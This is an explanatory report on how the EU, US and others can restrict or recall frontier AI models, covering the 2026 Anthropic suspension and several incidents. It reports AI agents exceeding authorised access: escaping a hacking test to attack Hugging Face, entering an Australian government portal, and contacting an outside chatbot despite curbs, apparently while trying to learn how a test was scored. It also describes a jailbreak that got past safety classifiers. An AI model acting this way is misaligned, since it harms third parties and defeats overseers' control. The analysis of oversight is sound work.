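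| Article 92 | Access to the model for testing, including its source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Steps to comply with the Act; safety measures; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Where "necessary and appropriate"; for safety measures, after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Article 101 | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For a deliberate or negligent breach, including a failure to meet the demands above |

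The Act describes every demand before the fine, even a recall, as a "request". These requests are binding in practice because a developer risks a fine each time it withholds information, refuses access to its model or leaves the model on sale after a recall.

The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of an Article 91 request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It may talk to the developer before sending the request.

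An evaluation under Article 92 goes further, because officials do not have to rely on the developer's account. After consulting a board of the member states' representatives, the AI Office can test the model through an API (the connection other software uses to reach the model) or by other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do this. But Articles 91 to 93 give it no right to enter a developer's premises, so an AI Office evaluator has less physical access than a Euratom inspector at a fuel factory. Evaluators may have trouble noticing if the developer gives them a safer version of the model than the one its own staff use.

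Article 93 lets the Commission require safety measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but its clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not mention an evaluation. In an emergency the Commission might therefore go straight to these harsher measures. A court would still expect evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

The Commission may open talks with the developer before it requests a measure under Article 93. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers in those talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

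### What a developer is owed, and how long it takes

The Commission must tell a developer the grounds for any measure and how to appeal. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to comment before restricting a model, although in urgent cases it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply.

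The developer can then go to court, but the Commission's decision stays in force unless the judges suspend it. In this respect, the developer of a recalled AI model has less protection than the factory in Lingen had. The judges can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Act sets no limit on how long the whole sequence may take. Experience with the EU's other digital laws suggests that a contested fine takes years. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026. The Commission had opened its first investigations of Google under that law in March 2024, and the fines presumably came from those. A restriction on a dangerous model could come much sooner, but the Commission has not yet tried to impose one, so nobody knows how soon.

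### The powers in use since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, within four weeks of gaining the power to do so. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, while Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU.

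The requests fell into two groups. One covered safety and security, including tests by outside experts, protection against theft and sabotage, and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its Executive Vice-President for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

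Reports differ on what the figure of 30 covers. The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) applied it to the safety requests and said some of the companies were Chinese. Mondaq separates the groups in more detail and is easier to rely on.

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be punished for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes the same rule for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, so a developer of a general-purpose model would be unwise to conclude from the title that it may ignore the letter.

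After agents built on OpenAI's models had escaped their limits in several incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously threatened a recall publicly over specific incidents. According to etailment, Regnier would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, though a recall would depend on that.

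The Commission is also building secure environments in which it can test the most advanced models itself, and has been in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. It needs these environments because a written answer to an information request is the developer's own account. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes other sources of evidence, including a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under the Act, that panel can alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a risk across the EU.

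Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October and that the requests did not mean it had found any breach. The Commission appears not to have imposed any restriction, recall or fine under these powers by early December.

### What closing the market can do

Italy has shown that the threat of losing a market can change a developer's behaviour quickly. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to keep their data out of training. The order was based on privacy law, but a restriction under the AI Act would work the same way, by making continued sales depend on changes to the product.

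The same authority had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025. When the authority questioned it, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek continued developing models in China.

A developer can also leave the European market before anyone orders it to. In 2024 Meta withheld from EU users a new model that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation. A recall is the Commission's strongest measure, but once a model has left the European market, the Commission can only fine its developer. European companies and hospitals that had built services on the model would also lose access to it.

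The maximum fine is above €15 million for any company with a turnover of more than €500 million, because the 3 per cent limit then applies. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The daily penalties in the American AI Kill Switch Act would reach a similar sum in about a month and keep rising, whereas Article 101 has no daily penalty for a developer that keeps refusing to comply. Such a developer might still pay the fine rather than abandon a model that it expected to earn far more from. The fine would also be difficult to collect if the developer had no money or property in Europe.

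### A training run in another country

The Commission's power is weakest before a model reaches the market, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development at that stage. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Both claims are plausible for a model that its developer is preparing to sell in Europe. But it is hard to see how the Act would reach a model that an American company trained in the United States and used only for its own research, as developers increasingly do with their most capable systems.

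Even if the Act did apply, the Commission could not stop the training. It has no authority over a data-centre operator in Texas, and American police would not enforce its order. The Commission could warn the developer that it would keep the finished model out of Europe, or fine the developer over other models already on sale there. The developer would then have to choose between the training run and its European business.

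The hypothetical attack on hospitals shows the same gap. If country B were an EU member, the Commission could write directly to the developer in country A, whereas the director of an international body would have to go through A's government. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw its model from the European market. But the agents breaking into B's hospitals run on servers in A, and they would keep running even if every European customer lost access. Only the threat of a fine or of losing those customers might persuade the developer to halt the agents, and the developer would have to act within hours.

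Withdrawal is similarly weak against a model whose weights anyone can download. The Commission could order the developer to stop distributing it in the EU, but copies already on European computers would keep working. Releasing the weights does not exempt the developer from the Act's systemic-risk duties.

The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened countries with tariffs and limits on chip exports if their digital rules discriminated against American companies. Europe buys most of its advanced AI chips from American firms, so before recalling a leading American model, the Commission would have to consider whether European data centres might lose some of their chip supply. The United States would find it harder to punish several large markets acting together.

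### Is the Act enough?

Virkkunen told reporters in October that the EU has sufficient tools against AI systems that escape control, and defended the Act's ability to keep up with the technology. Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced". That was true of the duties on general-purpose models, but not of the whole Act. In July 2026 the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Those for systems used in areas such as hiring now apply from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028.

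A defender of the Act can point out that the Commission now has legal rights no other international institution has. It can demand a developer's safety records and test the model without asking the American or Chinese government. It began using these powers within weeks of receiving them.

Companies have objected that the rules are too heavy. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, so Meta's refusal was mainly a protest against how the Commission reads the law.

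The stronger criticism is that a law about products entering a market is poorly suited to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still testing the model. If the Commission had had all its present powers in July 2026, it could have demanded an explanation afterwards, but it had no evaluators in the company. Virkkunen's answer depends on reading the life-cycle rules broadly enough to cover such tests, and no court has yet ruled on that reading.

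The Commission joined the call for a possible international oversight body, which suggests that it does not see European law as enough for every danger. Joining would make little sense if the EU could already control models trained elsewhere.

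## The United States in 2026: a government order that took two AI models offline

The European Commission can threaten to close its market to a model, but the United States has direct authority over the companies that run many of the leading models. It used that authority on Friday 12 June 2026 against Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco. By the end of the night, two of the company's models were unavailable to all customers worldwide.

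### The concern

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They shared the same underlying system, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Claude Mythos 5 had few safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. According to a person close to the company quoted by the Miami Herald, the US government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

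Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

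The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official said the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and compared the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the affair a misunderstanding and does not mention any request to pause. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find.

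### What the government ordered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

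He relied on export-control law, which mainly governs goods and technology that leave the country. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A new export rule normally requires public consultation. The Commerce Department can avoid this by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

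### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. With a few weeks' notice, it could perhaps have kept serving American organisations that vouched for their own staff.

The order did not fit the danger well either. American criminals could have used the jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, so even a perfect nationality check would have left Fable 5 open to them. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests the order singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which risked excluding some of the researchers who could fix the problem.

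### How the suspension ended

Officials and the company negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if it did not comply, DW reported. Anthropic also promised the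 government earlier access to its most capable new models, with staff and computing power to help test them.

The dispute left the government with more influence over future releases than it had at the start of June, when President Trump signed an executive order that made testing before release voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Developers that saw a competitor lose its best models for 18 days may feel they have little choice but to follow it.

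### What the order could and could not do

The June suspension shows that a state can get a deployed model withdrawn within hours without controlling it directly. Officials sent a letter, and Anthropic's staff cut off users' access. If the officials' account is right, the suspension also shows that a binding order can get compliance when a request has failed, because the company turned down the request and obeyed the order the same evening.

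However, Anthropic was an unusually easy company to command. It was American, it had confidentially filed to go public, and it expected to settle the dispute soon. It also supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models, though by a fairer process. A developer that expected an order to ruin it, or that kept its servers in a country willing to protect it, might have ignored the letter or gone to court before complying.

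The order also restricted only the use of two finished models, not training, and Anthropic continued training classifiers while the order was in force. OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training later in the year.

The order also did not test what happens when copies are out of reach, because customers used the models through Anthropic or its cloud partners. Other models with similar abilities remained available. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code as Fable 5. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, anyone who wanted the code could have got it from another model throughout the 18 days.

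### Objections to the order

Critics could not judge the evidence because the government did not publish it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's staff had asked the questions any defender would ask. Kessler answered that the government makes its own assessments through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. But according to Anthropic, researchers at that centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. This makes the government's silence harder to defend, though it doesn't prove that the order was a mistake, because strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap.

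Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the order. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said that "is informed" letters do not require such a review. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Six days after the order, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether he had first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Criticism continued in August, when the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter objecting to the process and its lack of transparency.

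The legal basis was doubtful as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the weights or the code, and the department's own earlier rules treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. An Anthropic customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before any court had time to settle the matter.

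Critics say the order was disproportionate because officials went straight to the harshest measure. Rasser argues that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating such a risk and no remedies between doing nothing and a shutdown. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers. A defender of the order could argue that Anthropic took about two weeks to produce its fix, and that the jailbreak would have kept working in the meantime. The strength of that defense depends on whether the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks believed or whether older models could do the same things. The government has not published anything that would let outsiders determine which is true.

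### The block on Britain's evaluators

The US government also used its authority over American developers to block them from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, an allied government body that tests advanced models, early access to their systems. The US lifted the block in October 2026.

The institute works by invitation, and developers had been willing to invite it. Before Fable 5's release, it had helped test the model's safeguards alongside the American government. The United States was therefore using its reserved national control against a close ally's evaluators, not protecting a reluctant company from foreign inspection.

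Britain got its access back because the United States changed its mind, and it could lose that access again the same way. An international inspectorate that relied on agreements with developers would face the same risk. It could sign an agreement with every American laboratory and still lose access to all of them through one decision by the US government. To prevent that, the United States would have to promise in a treaty not to block the inspectors.

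### Two proposals for a standing power

The June order rested on a law that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the White House accord that developers signed in September is voluntary. Members of Congress and California officials have each proposed a power designed for AI emergencies. The table compares the text of the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, with UA.News's description of the California proposal.

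| | AI Kill Switch Act | California proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding an ability from monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans will lose control |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials |
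| Limit on the order | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Review | The company can petition the Secretary within 48 hours and a federal appeals court within 60 days | A court reviews the order afterwards, and a judge can suspend it on request |
| When the order ends | No rule | Once the danger has passed |
| Status | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 | A recommendation that the legislature would have to enact |

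Neither power would clearly have covered the June case. The federal bill mostly defines an incident as an AI system behaving in a way its developer did not intend, whereas Amazon's researchers got a model to do what they asked. California's officials would have needed compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and nothing the government has made public comes close to that. Critics of the June order would consider these limits a strength of both proposals, while someone who thinks the jailbreak was dangerous would consider them a gap.

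The federal bill may also miss new models. Its $500 million threshold is based on what a company earned from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, a model released in June would fall below the threshold, however dangerous it is, because it earned nothing the year before. If it means a whole family of products, the largest developers are covered. The Secretary could settle this, because the bill lets the department update its definitions by rule.

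California's proposal is better on timing because officials could act before anyone was hurt. The federal bill allows an emergency order only after an incident, but it counts some events that cause no harm, such as a model hiding one of its abilities from a monitoring system. A Secretary could use that clause to target a company they disliked. The main protection would be the requirement that orders be proportionate, which a court would have to enforce.

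The federal bill's larger weakness is that it has no rule for ending an order. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, was one of the four House members who asked Lutnick in June what criteria he would use to lift the restrictions and who would decide. Lieu's bill specifies neither. A company can petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not reply within five days. The company then has the rest of the 60 days to go to court. If the danger passed in the third month, the company would have no clear way under the bill to get the order lifted.

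A developer could also refuse to comply for some time, because the Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing the daily fines. The Attorney General could ask a federal court to intervene sooner.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he adds that companies might do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, which partly answers his point about speed. But Lutnick knew which company and models he wanted to stop, whereas investigators might need days to identify the developer in an attack by AI agents.

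The bill would leave the export-control route open because it amends a different law. A future Commerce Secretary who could not meet the bill's conditions could still send another private letter. To make the new procedure the only one, Congress would have to restrict this use of export controls. Otherwise, it could state plainly that it allows this use.

Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the bill fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a stronger position because House Democrats will control the chamber and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post.

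California's plan also depends partly on Congress. As introduced, another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could block the shorter reporting deadlines California wants, though the bill does not list a power to order shutdowns among the barred areas. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but she had not published the new text by late November.

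The federal bill offers some help to the hospitals in country B. It does not require the ten deaths or the $100 million in damage to occur in the United States, so the Secretary could order an American developer to stop agents that were attacking another country. But B's government would have no right to demand that order, or to see the reasons if the Secretary refused.

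## The AI incidents of 2026: who investigated, who was told and who could act

When the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline in June, it knew which company to write to. A month later, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to establish that the agents were probably its own. Until then, no government could have been confident that OpenAI was the right company to send a similar letter to.

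### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when the agents left the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give the main dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
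| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried it out, and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |

Hugging Face could defend its own machines but could not reach the agents, which OpenAI was running. OpenAI could have halted them at any time, but it moved to contain them only after linking them to the break-in, which had ended a week earlier. The director of an international body would have known of a victim on 16 July but would not have known which developer to give an order to until 20 July.

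The body might have shortened that gap with a different power, that of asking every frontier developer to check its own agents' activity and answer within a day. WHO similarly asks states to verify reports of outbreaks. But asking may not produce a true answer. When the IAEA asked governments about the ruthenium cloud of 2017, all of them denied having had an accident. Developers would need to keep records good enough to answer accurately and face a penalty for answering falsely.

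Both companies are American, so the attack raised no question of jurisdiction. Federal officials still had no law written for such a case, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered it.

### What the outside investigators could require

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, each examined the attack. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

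METR must have seen detailed records to produce those figures, so OpenAI evidently gave it real access. But neither organisation is a regulator, and both depended on OpenAI's agreement. If OpenAI had withheld a log, METR could have complained publicly or refused to endorse the company's account. It could not have made OpenAI produce the log, questioned an engineer who declined to talk, or ordered changes to how OpenAI runs its tests. By contrast, if an American factory turns away a chemical weapons inspector, the inspector can rely on the government to ask a judge for a warrant.

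Two American institutions did have the power to compel answers. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026), and Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. An official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, was investigating several AI developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The commission can demand records and ask a court to enforce the demand. Both institutions can establish what went wrong, but neither works fast enough to have helped Hugging Face in July.

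Biometric Update reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. The panel assesses evidence for governments but cannot compel a company to provide any.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to the company's account in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, provides figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients.

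Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the intrusion in September, at least two months after it happened. A government review then found that the agent had not accessed any sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update. Australia therefore seems to have suffered little harm. If the files had contained patients' records, those patients would have gone at least two months without knowing that they needed to protect themselves.

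No treaty required the United States to warn Australia, because AI has no equivalent of the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents. California's reporting rule would not have required a warning either, because developers report to the state and not to a foreign victim.

Australian officials did not need anyone's permission to take the portal offline, repair it and study its logs to see which files the agent had opened. But the logs could not show what the agent had done with the contents, or whether it had tried and failed to get into other Australian sites. The officials needed OpenAI's records to find that out, and they could request those records but had no power to seize them.

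Australian police could open a criminal investigation and ask American authorities to collect evidence under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. Such requests often take months. Police would also need a suspect, and laws against hacking generally require that a person intended the unauthorised access. Apparently nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to enter the portal. A parliamentary committee could summon the company's staff in Australia, but it could not enforce a summons against an executive in San Francisco.

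Australia also could not order OpenAI to halt the exercise, preserve its logs or admit investigators. It could have threatened to restrict OpenAI's products in Australia, as the European Commission can in Europe. The threat might have made the company more cooperative, but the model was still in testing, so keeping it out of the Australian market would not have stopped it.

Besides the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed one of its own, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Because the developers disclosed these cases themselves, it is hard to know how many similar incidents have gone unnoticed or unreported.

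### Pauses that the developers controlled

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in response. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

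OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. It stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. The company said it would resume training once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

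Voluntary pauses have an advantage over government orders. A developer can stop work as soon as its engineers are worried, without satisfying a court or proving that a catastrophe is imminent. It can also stop training, which the June order against Anthropic did not restrict.

When a developer chooses to pause, it also decides what the pause covers and when it ends. OpenAI's August pause lasted almost as long as the 18 days for which Anthropic's models were offline in June. Anthropic had to convince the Commerce Department before it could restore its models, but OpenAI decided for itself when to restart. Outsiders who thought OpenAI had restarted too soon had no right to extend the pause and no agreed way to check that it had happened.

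### Evaluators inside the company

As a partial answer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers embed outside evaluators. Biometric Update describes the proposed access as similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

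In July, an evaluator embedded at OpenAI with access to the agents' logs might have connected them to Hugging Face's announcement the day it appeared. METR instead had to reconstruct the attack afterwards. An embedded evaluator could also have told the public whether a pause was real.

Employee-like access does not give evaluators authority. Most employees can read a log and raise an alarm, but they cannot stop a training run over their managers' objections. A developer would have to write that power into the evaluators' contract and promise not to end the contract because they used it. Evaluators would also need permission to report what they saw to someone outside the company.

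The US government, as well as the developer, might be an obstacle. It could try to exclude a foreign evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, as it did with Britain's AI Security Institute.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control. One provision deals directly with the summer's incidents. According to Mascellino, it calls for companies to stop their models from breaking into computer systems or using them in unintended ways.

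| Layer | What it does | Whom it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks | The company's own engineers, through their managers |
| Internal oversight team | Checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Whomever the company allows it to |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work | Nobody |
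| Independent committee of the board | Receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company fixes problems | The company's management |

The board committee comes closest to an outsider with power, because independent directors do not work for the managers they supervise. But they owe their duties to the company, and their seats depend on whoever elects them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes and could replace directors who stopped a project he wanted.

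Business Standard points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each developer can therefore choose its own auditor and tests, which will make the results difficult to compare. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

None of the four layers includes a report to a government or a victim. If a similar intrusion happened in Australia, a developer could comply fully with the accord by informing its board, without telling the Australian government.

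Mascellino reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But it creates no legal duty for that person to enforce.

The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce these controls indirectly. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the commission has used that law against businesses that broke their published privacy promises. It could try the same argument against a developer that announced these controls and then neglected them. It would have to show that the failure misled consumers in a way that mattered to them, which would be harder with a promise about internal tests than with one about customers' data.

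The accord took effect at once, while the proposed federal and Californian laws were still waiting for votes. It also gets rival companies to accept the principle of outside assessment, which may make a later law easier to pass. But for now, a developer that rejected its auditor's findings would answer only to its board and the press.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The accord covers only American companies. The United States and China have also been discussing how to warn each other of incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal did not cover American controls on chip exports.

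Trump and Xi Jinping accepted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, which would continue by November. The Chinese text, carried in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), contains the same two commitments.

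The Chinese text refers to AI, while the American text refers to "super intelligence" and claims that both leaders agreed to use that term. The difference could cause trouble if either side wanted to read the agreement narrowly. The United States had not settled on a federal definition of "super intelligence". An executive order signed on 29 September gave officials 60 days to propose one.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Either government would be able to use the channel to alert the other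 quickly to a serious incident involving its own models.

That last condition does not cover what happened to Hugging Face, which learned of the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. A Chinese hospital attacked by unidentified agents would need its government to ask Washington whether the agents were American. In describing the channel, Bessent did not say whether it would carry such questions or whether the other side would have to answer them.

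### What counts as an incident, and who answers?

EconoTimes noted that, as of 17 November, public documents did not specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either government should do after an alert.

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche worried about agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

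With a loose definition, officials could call early about something odd without first arguing over whether it met a threshold. But they could also decide that an embarrassing failure did not count, and the agreement as published would give the other side no grounds for complaint.

Staffing matters because a line is useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. For AI incidents, the person answering would also need to reach the right developer quickly, even at night, and understand what its engineers said.

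A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what a duty to act could look like. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon it was also had to make every effort to make it harmless. A similar agreement on AI could require the government of the country where the agents were running to make the developer halt them. The channel agreed in September has no published duty of this kind.

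Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, but did not visibly settle any of this. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-owned Global Times.

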